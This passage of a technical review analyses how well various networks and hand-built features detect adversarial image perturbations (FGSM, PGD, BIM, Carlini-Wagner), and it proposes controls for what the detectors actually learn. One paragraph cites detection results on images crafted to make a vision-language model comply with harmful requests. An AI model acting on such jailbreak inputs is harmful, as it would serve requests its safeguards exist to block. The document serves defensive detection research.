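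With 5,000 test images, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points at 59% accuracy, 0.4 at 92% and 0.14 at 99%. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so AlexNet's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57.6% to 60.4%. Sampling error is too small to explain the 36-point gap between AlexNet and ResNet-152 on cross-entropy images, but it could explain why VGG-16 scored one point higher than ResNet-34 on the same images, especially since the published figures are whole numbers from the best of several runs.

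### AlexNet's 59% on cross-entropy images

Most of AlexNet's errors on these images were missed attacks, but it did detect some sign of the perturbation. It caught 30% of the adversarial images, while a detector that flagged 12% of images at random would have caught about 12% of them.

Would a different threshold have helped? A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose the detector's raw scores for clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for adversarial images follow the same curve shifted up by *d*. Flagging 12% of clean images puts the threshold 1.17 above the clean average. Flagging 30% of adversarial images puts it 0.52 above the adversarial average. The shift is therefore

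$$d = 1.17 - 0.52 = 0.65.$$

The best threshold in this model lies halfway between the two averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For *d* = 0.65 that is 63%, with an AUC of about 0.68. Moving the threshold would therefore gain only about four points, so the low accuracy comes mainly from the overlap between the two sets of scores. The same calculation gives *d* = 2.8 for AlexNet on the sign images and 3.3 for ResNet-152 on the cross-entropy images. Real scores may not follow bell curves. For example, AlexNet may have recognised one group of heavily perturbed images and missed nearly all the others.

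Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to the complexity of their convolutional layers. The number of weights doesn't explain the differences, since AlexNet has about five times as many as ResNet-18. Depth seems to matter. ResNet-34 has the same kind of first layer and blocks as ResNet-18 but more of the blocks, and its accuracy on cross-entropy images was 91%, compared with 79% for ResNet-18.

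But depth doesn't explain why VGG-16 beat ResNet-18 on all four attacks. One possible reason is that VGG-16's first layer samples the image more finely. It applies its filters at every pixel, while the ResNets apply theirs at every second pixel in each direction and AlexNet at every fourth. AlexNet still scored above 90% on two of the attacks, so its first layer must preserve some perturbations well enough for them to be detected.

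### All four attacks together

A detector in use would have to recognise several kinds of attack. Ozbulak and colleagues also trained each network on the combined dataset, with these results:

| Percentage correct | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy images | 53 | 83 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| Sign images | 76 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Logit images | 71 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
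| Two-class logit images | 52 | 84 | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| All adversarial images | 64 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 97 |
| Clean images | 81 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| Overall | 72 | 92 | 95 | 95 | 98 |

AlexNet missed more than a third of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. ResNet-152 missed 3% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones.

Mixing the attacks in training seems to have made three of them harder for AlexNet to detect and one easier. Its balanced accuracy fell from 92% to about 79% on sign images, from 94% to 76% on logit images, and from about 75% to 67% on two-class logit images, but rose from 59% to 67% on cross-entropy images. ResNet-18 also improved on cross-entropy images, from about 80% to 89%. The combined training set is four times as large, and the other attacks may leave patterns that help a network recognise cross-entropy images.

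The improvement may not be real, though. Three quarters of the clean images in the combined dataset came from ImageNet-10K, while all the adversarial images came from the ImageNet validation set. If AlexNet wrongly flagged 35% of the clean validation photographs and 14% of the ImageNet-10K ones, its overall false alarm rate would still be 19%. Its balanced accuracy on validation photographs attacked with cross-entropy would then be 59%, the same as before. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report false alarms separately for the two collections.

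### Why sign-based attacks are the easiest to detect

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that the sign attack is the easiest to detect, as Gong, Wang and Ku had found earlier. In the one-attack experiments, this holds for four of the five networks if ties count. The exception is AlexNet, whose accuracy was 94% on logit images and 92% on sign images. It flagged 94% of the adversarial images in both cases, but it raised more false alarms on clean images when trained on the sign attack, which accounts for the whole difference.

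One reason is that a sign attack spreads its changes evenly across the image, including plain areas such as sky or a blank wall, where a photograph normally has little fine variation. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so they can respond to a pattern that appears almost everywhere at thousands of positions.

Sign attacks also make the largest possible change for a given ε. If an attack moves each of *n* pixel values by exactly ε, as FGSM does, the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ is

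$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}.$$

Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by ε = 0.004 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.55, the longest possible when no value can change by more than ε. An attack that concentrates its changes in a few important places might reach the same ε with a much shorter perturbation.

The experiments of Ozbulak and colleagues make it hard to separate the effect of a perturbation's pattern from the effect of its size. When they multiplied every loss's steps by the same constant, the sign attack added far more perturbation than the others. In their equal-perturbation comparison, cross-entropy needed the smallest total L2 change to reach the target label, and the two-class logit loss needed less than the logit loss. Detection accuracy followed much the same order, highest for sign and logit images, lower for two-class logit images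 and lowest for cross-entropy images. The detectors may therefore have been responding largely to the size of the perturbation. A researcher could test this by scaling all four kinds of perturbation to the same L2 length before training the detectors.

Some evidence suggests that detection depends on a perturbation's pattern as well as its size. *Protego* (2025) tests detectors for attacks on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Its FGSM and PGD perturbations have almost identical average sizes, yet AUC was higher for FGSM in five of six comparisons and equal in the sixth. PGD's many steps can partly cancel out, which may leave a less regular pattern than FGSM's single step.

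FGSM was also much less effective than PGD. It fooled ViT-B/16, one of the transformers, on 48% of images, compared with 95% for PGD. A high detection score for FGSM can therefore include many images that would not have fooled the model.

Sign attacks aren't always easier to detect than attacks based on logits. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no pretrained network. It reduces each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequency spectrum, brightness gradients, edges, texture, and distance from a reference set of clean images, then trains a small classifier on those numbers. A support vector machine scored 97.8% on FGSM, 98.1% on PGD and 98.4% on Carlini and Wagner's attack. An ensemble of decision trees scored 99.75%, 99.85% and 99.70% on the same attacks.

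Those results also show that a detector can exceed 99% on a known attack without deep layers or ImageNet weights. They don't prove that decision trees would beat AlexNet on the cross-entropy images, because those attacks may have left strong traces.

### Cancer scans and perturbation size

Joel and colleagues varied the strength of the attack as well as its type. They trained all their detectors on BIM images, then tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM. Each cell gives the percent accuracy at ε = 0.004 and then at ε = 0.008. The last three detectors in each group use frozen features from a DenseNet-121.

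| Scan and detector | BIM | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CT** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4 / 99.1 | 99.7 / 99.8 | 99.0 / 99.1 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 96.9 | 95.1 / 96.7 |
| Random forest | 81.2 / 89.1 | 90.6 / 95.8 | 93.9 / 96.2 |
| Support vector machine | 86.9 / 91.4 | 92.6 / 96.2 | 93.5 / 96.0 |
| **Mammography** | | | |
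| ResNet-50 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.7 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 |
| Logistic regression | 69.8 / 83.0 | 75.6 / 84.2 | 70.4 / 83.8 |
| Random forest | 61.7 / 75.9 | 67.1 / 78.9 | 58.8 / 67.7 |
| Support vector machine | 68.7 / 80.6 | 74.4 / 82.0 | 67.9 / 81.0 |
| **Brain MRI** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 / 88.4 | 90.0 / 92.2 | 73.3 / 89.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.8 / 91.7 | 80.5 / 93.5 | 90.0 / 94.4 |
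| Logistic regression | 87.0 / 95.3 | 93.9 / 95.3 | 95.1 / 95.3 |
| Random forest | 70.9 / 97.9 | 86.9 / 97.9 | 96.5 / 97.9 |
| Support vector machine | 81.3 / 84.1 | 83.9 / 84.1 | 84.1 / 84.1 |

Only the BIM column covers the attack used in training, but PGD is nearly the same attack and FGSM is the one-step version of BIM. BIM was often the hardest to detect, even though the detectors were trained on it. On MRI at the lower strength, four of the five detectors did worse on BIM than on either PGD or FGSM. BIM's steps can partly cancel out, which may leave many pixels with less than the full change that FGSM makes.

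The gap between fine-tuning and frozen features was largest on the mammograms. Both fine-tuned networks scored at least 98.7% in every test, while no classifier using frozen features scored above 84.2%. The pixels clearly contained evidence of the attack, but DenseNet's original features preserved much less of it. Joel and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple boundaries almost completely separated the features of clean and adversarial medical images. Their mammogram results don't fit that finding well, since logistic regression, which uses such a boundary, reached only 75.6% on PGD at ε = 0.004.

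ResNet-50's accuracy rounded to 100% on all six mammogram tests. That would be an excellent result if the perturbation were the only difference between the classes. But a difference in file processing could also produce this score, so the ε = 0 control is needed.

Doubling ε never lowered accuracy in any of the 45 comparisons. The bell-curve model may explain why the size of the gain varies. If the shift *d* grows in proportion to ε, doubling ε from a point where *d* = 1 raises accuracy from 69% to 84%. Doubling it again raises accuracy to 98%, leaving little room for further gains. The accuracy of logistic regression on BIM mammograms rose from 69.8% to 83.0%, close to the first of those steps. The model is approximate because its threshold changes with ε, while a trained detector's threshold normally stays fixed.

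With a fixed threshold, false alarms also limit accuracy. A stronger attack can raise the detection rate to 100%, but it doesn't change the clean images, which make up half of each test. The support vector machine's accuracy on MRI stopped rising at 84.1% under all three attacks, which is consistent with catching every adversarial image and raising a false alarm on about 32% of the clean ones. The random forest's limit of 97.9% would mean a false alarm rate of about 4%. These estimates assume that Joel and colleagues used the same trained detector at both attack strengths.

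Joel and colleagues found that a detector trained on small perturbations was better at detecting small perturbations. But when the perturbations in the training images were too small, the detector could no longer learn to tell adversarial images from clean ones.

They also argue that the images their detectors miss are mostly weak attacks that do less damage to the diagnosis. This argument isn't convincing for the DenseNet detector on MRI. Its best accuracy across the six tests was 94.4%, so its false alarm rate was at most 11.2%. Its accuracy on PGD at ε = 0.004 was 80.5%, which means it missed at least about 28% of the adversarial scans. The protected classifier labelled fewer than 8% of the adversarial scans correctly. If both figures come from the same scans, at least a fifth of the adversarial scans got past the detector and received a wrong diagnosis.

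ε alone doesn't determine how easy an attack is to detect. Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) comply with harmful requests. Accuracy rose from 86.8% at ε = 16/255 to 92.4% at 32/255 and 94.8% at 64/255, and reached 98.2% when the attack had no limit. The weakest of these attacks allowed about 16 times the change per pixel of Joel and colleagues' weaker attacks, yet several of the cancer-scan detectors had higher accuracies.

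### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors often start from much larger pretrained networks. Zhang and colleagues combined their CLIP adapter with a few trainable word vectors, which they added to the text labels "clean" and "adversarial". They trained a separate version on each of eight attacks, most of them variants of FGSM. Each version scored between 99.50% and 99.95% on the attack it was trained on at ε = 5/255, and 99.70% to 99.99% at ε = 10/255.

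Accuracy can be misleading here because the two classes are very unequal. Zhang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. If *e* is the share of wrong answers and *q* the smaller class's share of the test set, then for small *e*

$$1 - \text{macro-F1} \approx \frac{e}{4q(1-q)}.$$

A version trained on all eight attacks reached 99.87% accuracy and 99.51% macro-F1 on seven of them. With *e* = 0.0013 and 1 − macro-F1 = 0.0049, the formula gives a *q* of about 7%. The smaller class is presumably the clean one, as in the training set, so a detector that labeled every image adversarial would be about 93% accurate.

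The CLIP detector is still very good under this estimate. Even if all its errors were false alarms, it would wrongly flag only about 2% of clean faces. The ResNet-18 is harder to judge. If its test set had the same mix of clean and adversarial images, it could have a false alarm rate of almost 30% despite its 97.9% accuracy on FGSM.

In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained XceptionNet, a convolutional network, on artificial noise that imitates FGSM perturbations. They tested it on other attacks, which are harder to detect than familiar ones, and report an AUC of 0.991 for both BIM and PGD.

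The table compares these results with those of AlexNet and the other detectors. ε is on the 0 to 1 scale, and a dash means that no single value applies or that none was published.

| Detector | Images | Attack in the test | ε | Clean : adversarial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Ozbulak and colleagues | ImageNet | Four losses, one at a time | – | 1 : 1 | 59–94% accuracy |
| ResNet-152, Ozbulak and colleagues | ImageNet | Four losses, one at a time | – | 1 : 1 | 95–99% accuracy |
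| ResNet-50, Joel and colleagues | Cancer scans | BIM | 0.004 | 1 : 1 | 85.8–100% accuracy |
| DenseNet-121, Joel and colleagues | Cancer scans | BIM | 0.004 | 1 : 1 | 75.8–98.7% accuracy |
| CLIP with adapter and word vectors, Zhang and colleagues | Faces | Eight attacks, one at a time | 0.020 | About 1 : 13 (estimate) | 99.50–99.95% accuracy |
| XceptionNet, Wang and colleagues | ImageNet100 | BIM and PGD, neither used in training | 0.016 | 1 : 1 | 0.991 AUC |
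| Decision trees on 51 features, Yang and colleagues | Photographs | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner | – | 1 : 1 | 99.70–99.85% accuracy |

The detectors of Sharawy and colleagues aren't in the table because they have no accuracy for any particular attack.

The last column is not a reliable ranking, because class balance alone can change a score greatly. With the same threshold, AlexNet's 59% on cross-entropy images would fall to 34% if the test had 13 adversarial images for every clean one, as the CLIP detector's test may have had.

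The choice of measure matters just as much. AlexNet's precision on the balanced test is 71% (750 of the 1,050 images it flagged were adversarial), but its F1 score is 0.42. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports precision, recall (the detection rate) and F1 at a threshold intended to keep false alarms at 2%. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate detector for each of five attacks and reports AUC. Converting either set of figures into an accuracy at AlexNet's threshold would require the underlying scores.

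The experiments also used different images and attacks. A perturbation may be easier to find in an aligned face or a smooth scan than in a busy ImageNet photograph, and an ε of 0.020 lets each pixel change five times as much as an ε of 0.004. Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable. ResNet-152 clearly beat AlexNet on the same ImageNet images, and both fine-tuned networks clearly beat the frozen-feature classifiers on the same mammograms. To compare AlexNet with a CLIP detector, a researcher would have to train both on the same files and measure their detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

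## Finding out which image features the detector uses

A detector could reach the accuracies in the previous section by using any of several differences between clean and adversarial images. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't investigate which ones their networks had learned, leaving that to future work. There are four main candidates.

| Possible signal | What the detector would respond to |
|---|---|
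| Noise texture | Small changes that make pixels differ from their neighbours |
| Frequency content | A changed balance between broad shading and fine detail |
| Unusual activations | Responses in later layers that ordinary photographs rarely produce |
| Processing traces | Differences in compression, resizing or rounding that have nothing to do with the attack |

The signals a detector could use overlap. Fine noise changes an image's frequency content and can also produce unusual activations in the pretrained network, so evidence that the detector uses one signal doesn't rule out the others.

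### Noise texture

Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in images. Hiding a message changes many pixels slightly, as an attack does, so the same methods may work on adversarial images. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, adapted an early steganalysis filter that predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{sum of 4 side neighbours}) - \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{sum of 4 corner neighbours})$$

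In a patch where every pixel has the value 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100. If an attack raises only the centre pixel to 104, the prediction stays at 100 and the error is 4. If the attack raises the whole patch to 104, the prediction also rises to 104 and the error is zero. The filter therefore responds to changes that differ from pixel to pixel.

The detector averages the errors over the image, giving more weight to smooth areas, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. (The published formula keeps the signs of the errors, so they would largely cancel, but the program may have used absolute values.) Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest average among 50,000 clean training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They saw no false alarms in any of their tests.

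They then used PGD to attack two classifiers, one trained normally and one also trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool.

| ε (0 to 1 scale) | Detection rate, ordinary classifier | Detection rate, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

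A filter with nine fixed numbers can thus detect some attacks perfectly, but these attacks were strong. At ε = 0.10, the filter caught about half of the attacks, and each pixel could still change by up to 25 grey levels. MNIST digits also have plain black backgrounds, which are much easier to predict than grass or hair in a photograph.

Which classifier was attacked also made a large difference. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained classifier changed more pixels in a uniform way, which brought them closer to the filter's predictions. A detector that relies on texture could therefore do much worse when the protected classifier changes, even if the attack algorithm and ε stay the same.

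Later steganalysis methods describe texture in more detail. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) applies two of them, SPAM and the Spatial Rich Model, to adversarial images. SPAM takes the differences between neighbouring pixels, limits them to the range from −3 to 3, and estimates how likely each difference is given the two before it. Three successive differences have 7³ = 343 possible combinations, and SPAM uses two sets of 343 features, for a total of 686. The Spatial Rich Model uses 45 pixel predictors and counts combinations of four neighbouring prediction errors.

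Features sensitive enough to detect adversarial changes also respond to ordinary image editing. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) cites earlier work that used steganalysis features to detect blurring and brightness correction. A high score with such features is therefore weak evidence that the detector is responding to the attack, unless the clean and adversarial images went through the same processing.

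### Frequency content

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form its broad shading, while the highest-frequency ones alternate from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression on the Fourier magnitudes alone in *SpectralDefense*. They attacked a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel images) and kept only the successful attacks. With a separate detector for each attack, they reached 98.1% accuracy on FGSM, 93.5% on BIM and 93.6% on PGD, all at ε = 0.03, or about eight grey levels. A detector trained on the phases failed on every attack.

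The magnitudes were of little use against two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Accuracy was 59.0% on DeepFool, which moves an image just across the classifier's nearest decision boundary, and 54.7% on Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with a detector using magnitude, phase and entropy (a measure of disorder). It scored 99% on FGSM and PGD with CIFAR-10, but 50% on DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack with ImageNet. Because the dataset changed along with the attack, Harder and colleagues' results are better evidence that the attack matters.

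It is tempting to conclude that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) gives partial support. Perturbations made against an ordinarily trained classifier had a larger share of their strength at high frequencies than natural images do. But this is partly because natural images have so little strength there. In a typical photograph, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency *f*. If a perturbation has equal power at every frequency, then

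$$\frac{\text{perturbation power}}{\text{image power}} \propto f^2.$$

The perturbation stands out from the image 100 times as much at 100 cycles per image as at 10. A detector may therefore rely on high frequencies even when the perturbation has equal power at low frequencies.

Other results also suggest that adversarial perturbations are not always high-frequency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that their frequencies depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that they also depend on which frequencies the attacked classifier uses. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compares clean images with FGSM and PGD adversarial images in each frequency band, across three datasets and four networks. The largest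 differences were in the upper part of the low-frequency range, and no choice of bands completely separated the perturbation from the image.

An attacker can also choose which frequencies to change. *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (Najafi, Morsali and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of FGSM and PGD that change an image's low frequencies and leave its fine detail alone. A detector that relies only on extra fine detail could miss these attacks.

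### The features FeatureLens uses

Yang and colleagues combined several kinds of measurement in FeatureLens, which exceeded 97% accuracy on known attacks. Its classifiers have only 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, and its 51 features are:

- Nine describe the frequency spectrum. They include the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands, the strength of the high band, and the spectrum's entropy.
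- Another 39 describe brightness gradients, which here means changes in brightness between nearby pixels. Three are the gradients' average, spread and entropy. The other 36 are a histogram of their directions.
- Two measure the density of edges and the average response of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and direction.
- The last measures how far the image is from a reference set of clean images.

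Yang and colleagues measured how much each feature reduced the loss when the decision trees used it to split the data. The middle band's share of energy, the entropy of the spectrum and one direction in the histogram were among the most useful. Shapley values, which measure each feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added, gave a similar ranking.

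Removing the 14 features with the lowest contributions cut performance by about 5%. That is a large loss for features that were supposed to matter little, so the classifiers may depend on combinations of features that the ranking doesn't capture. It is also unclear why one of 36 directions should be so informative, since an attack has no obvious reason to favour it.

FeatureLens's success implies that the signal in its test images is simple. Its features summarise the whole image, so the classifiers get no information about where a change is and don't need to recognise objects. If the signal in Ozbulak and colleagues' images were also simple, AlexNet's 58 million parameters would be far more than the task requires, and its low accuracy on some attacks would come from the kind of features it computes.

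However, FeatureLens's 98.4% to 99.7% on Carlini and Wagner's attack is hard to reconcile with the 54.7% that Harder and colleagues obtained. FeatureLens uses features other than frequency magnitudes, and its attacks may have been stronger. Larger images would also help, because a faint effect is easier to detect when averaged over more pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. Another possible explanation is a difference in file processing, since compression and resizing change many of the same statistics as the attacks do.

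### Activations inside AlexNet and VGG-16

Fourier magnitudes and brightness gradients are computed directly from the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) instead looked for evidence of adversarial perturbation inside pretrained networks. They made 4,000 adversarial images from ImageNet photographs with L-BFGS, an early attack that searches for a small perturbation that makes the network output a chosen label.

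Li and Li began by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them from image to image. Clean and adversarial images overlapped completely along the top two directions. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where activations normally vary very little, some adversarial images were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A classifier that used these last directions exceeded 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because the directions hardly affect the predicted class, so an attacker could easily remove the evidence.

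The adversarial images also had unusually low logits. A clean image had on average one class with a logit above 20, while only about one in a hundred adversarial images had any. The classifier was still confident about the adversarial images because the logits of the competing classes had fallen even further.

For their final detector, Li and Li used the convolutional layers. Each filter produces a map of responses across the image, which gives thousands of values from a single picture. For each filter, they recorded the smallest and largest response and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also applied PCA to the filters' responses. If a layer has *K* filters and *z*ᵢ holds their *K* responses at position *i*, the statistic for direction *k* is

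$$s_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{w_k^\top (z_i - \bar{z})}{\sigma_k} \right|$$

where *w*ₖ is the direction, *z̄* is the average response in clean images and σₖ is the usual spread along that direction. This makes six numbers per filter, or 576 for a first layer with 96 filters.

The detector is a cascade, a series of classifiers that clears some images as clean at each stage:

1. Train a support vector machine on statistics from the first convolutional layer, using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.
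2. Set its threshold so that nearly all adversarial images go on to the next stage. Li and Li chose 97% for AlexNet and 98% for VGG-16.
3. Accept every image below the threshold as clean.
4. Add the next layer's statistics for the remaining images and repeat.

The detector labels an image adversarial if no stage clears it. If stage *i* passes on a share *d*ᵢ of the adversarial images and *f*ᵢ of the clean ones, the overall detection and false alarm rates are

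$$D = \prod_i d_i, \qquad F = \prod_i f_i.$$

With AlexNet's five stages, *D* is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. If each stage also passed on half of the clean images it received, *F* would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A cascade can therefore work well even when each stage is a poor detector.

Li and Li trained on 45,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images and tested on 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial ones. The training set excluded the clean originals of the adversarial test images. Average accuracy over 20 trials was 83.4% with AlexNet and 90.7% with VGG-16. If the test kept those proportions, a detector that labeled every image clean would score 71.4%, only 12 points below AlexNet. AlexNet's AUC, which doesn't depend on class balance, was 0.907, clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

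They also tested each layer separately. They number the layers from 2, but they report five results for AlexNet and nine for VGG-16, which matches the number of layers they read from each network, so the table counts from 1.

| Convolutional layer | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
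| 6 | – | 73.9% |
| 7 | – | 74.2% |
| 8 | – | 71.2% |
| 9 | – | 74.3% |

In VGG-16, the evidence was strongest near the pixels. In AlexNet, it was weakest in the first layer and grew with depth.

Activations can reveal attacks that leave little trace in the Fourier magnitudes. Li and Li's method had an AUC above 0.9 on DeepFool images when it used the first three layers of a ResNet-50. Harder and colleagues' second detector, which uses the phases of a classifier's activations, did well on all five of their attacks, including the two that their pixel-based detector missed.

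A fine-tuned AlexNet may not be able to use the same evidence, since Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50. If it can't, the detector must rely on texture, frequency content or processing traces.

### Why AlexNet trails the other networks

Ozbulak and colleagues attribute VGG-16's lead to more complex convolutional layers. Li and Li also attribute it to the network's structure, suggesting that more layers place more constraints on the statistics.

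The number of layers can't be the whole reason, because two layers of VGG-16 were enough to match five of AlexNet. VGG-16's second layer scored 84.1% by itself, higher than any single AlexNet layer and slightly higher than the full AlexNet cascade.

One hypothesis from the previous section is that AlexNet's widely spaced first filters reduce the resolution too early. VGG-16's best single-layer result fits this, since it came from the last layer before that network shrinks the image. Designers of steganalysis networks also avoid early shrinking. Bonnet and colleagues note that these networks leave out pooling to preserve high-frequency signals.

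By a rough calculation, VGG-16 could detect a texture about 4 times fainter than AlexNet could. AlexNet's first layer measures the image at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions and VGG-16's at 224 × 224 = 50,176, about 16.6 times as many. Averaging *N* independent measurements reduces random variation by a factor of √*N*, and √16.6 ≈ 4. The real advantage is probably smaller, because VGG-16's measurements overlap heavily and each of its filters covers only 9 pixels, compared with 121 for AlexNet's.

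A good argument against the hypothesis is that AlexNet's first layer produces more values (55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400) than it takes in (227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587), so its spacing doesn't force it to discard information. With suitable filters, it could preserve a fine pattern. The detector may instead miss fainter perturbations because its pretrained filters respond mainly to edges and patches of colour, and fine-tuning doesn't change them enough.

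Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because AlexNet differs from the other networks in depth, filter size and spacing all at once. A direct test would change only the spacing. In PyTorch this takes one line:

```
net.features[0].stride = (2, 2)
```

The first layer then produces a 109 × 109 grid. The pretrained weights still fit, because PyTorch's AlexNet always pools its last convolutional output to 6 × 6. The researcher would fine-tune this network and the original on the same cross-entropy images. If accuracy rose from 59% to near VGG-16's 92%, the spacing would explain most of the gap. If it barely changed, depth or filter design would be more likely causes. The change also makes later layers cover a smaller part of the image, so a reverse test on a VGG-16 with a coarser first layer would help. Neither Ozbulak and colleagues nor Li and Li report such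 a test, so the role of the spacing remains a hypothesis.

### Testing with random noise of equal size

A detector trained on attacked images may have learned to detect any added noise. To check this, the researcher adds random noise of the same size to clean images and counts how many the detector flags. For FGSM, this means giving each value in the perturbation a random sign. Apart from clipping at black and white, every value in the image still changes by ε, so the perturbation's L2 length stays the same. For other attacks, the researcher can shuffle the perturbation's values among the pixels.

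If the detector flags the noisy images as often as the adversarial ones, it is detecting noise in general and may raise false alarms on grainy photographs taken in poor light. If it passes most of the noisy images, it must be using something about how the perturbation is arranged.

Shuffling also changes the perturbation's frequency content. The researcher can avoid this by randomising the phase of each frequency component and keeping its magnitude. A detector that relies only on these magnitudes should respond to the resulting noise much as it does to the attack.

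Ozbulak and colleagues don't report testing their networks on random noise. The closest published comparison is in Corbino's *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026), which uses a formula that measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. On one photograph of peppers, FGSM at ε = 16/255 raised the result to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth perturbation of equal amplitude changed it by less than 1%.

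This shows that the size of a change doesn't determine the formula's result. But it doesn't separate attacks from random noise, which would also make brightness change sharply from pixel to pixel. Wang and colleagues' XceptionNet detected BIM and PGD after training on artificial noise, so a noise-like texture seems to be enough to detect those two attacks.

### Low-pass filtering

A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Li and Li used one that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. If nine neighbouring pixels have independent random changes of +ε or −ε, the average of those changes has a standard deviation of only ε/3, while smooth areas of the photograph stay almost the same.

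On images that their detector had flagged, this filter raised the classifier's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among its five best guesses) from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original photographs. Much of the perturbation's effect on the classifier must therefore have come from fine detail. The experiment didn't test whether the detector still worked after filtering, and Ozbulak and colleagues don't report that test either.

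Researchers can test a classifier on blurred images, which lack high frequencies, but *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* points out that they can't run the opposite test, because removing low frequencies also removes the information needed to recognise the object. A detector trained on matched pairs doesn't need to recognise the object, so researchers can train one detector on images with only low frequencies and another on images with only high frequencies, and compare their accuracy.

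The detector needs retraining on the filtered images, since an existing detector may do badly on blurred images only because it was not trained on any. If a retrained detector also fails, the filter probably removed the features that distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

### Identical recompression

To test whether the detector relies on processing traces, the researcher saves the clean and adversarial images again at the same size and JPEG quality. Grommelt and colleagues used this approach to show that some detectors of AI-generated pictures relied on compression. Neither Ozbulak and colleagues nor Li and Li report using it on their adversarial images.

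A fall in the detector's accuracy on recompressed images would be hard to interpret, because recompression removes processing traces but also damages the perturbation. Running the protected classifier on the same images helps separate these effects. If the attack no longer fools the classifier, the perturbation has probably lost much of its strength, which may be why the detector fails. If the attack still fools the classifier but a retrained detector does much worse, the original detector was using something the attack doesn't need, such as a processing trace.

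Unrounded pixel values are another processing trace, and a common one. Only one of the four attacks that Bonnet and colleagues used produced whole-number grey levels without further processing.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels most affect a network's output. For a two-class detector, the simplest version takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to each pixel and displays its size:

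$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial (z_a - z_c)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

If the detector responds to noise texture, plain areas such as sky may stand out. Bright lines along the image's border would suggest a resizing or padding error, and a grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks would suggest JPEG compression, which works on blocks of that size.

The pictures that Ozbulak and colleagues describe as saliency maps show the perturbations that each attack added, not which pixels the detectors used.

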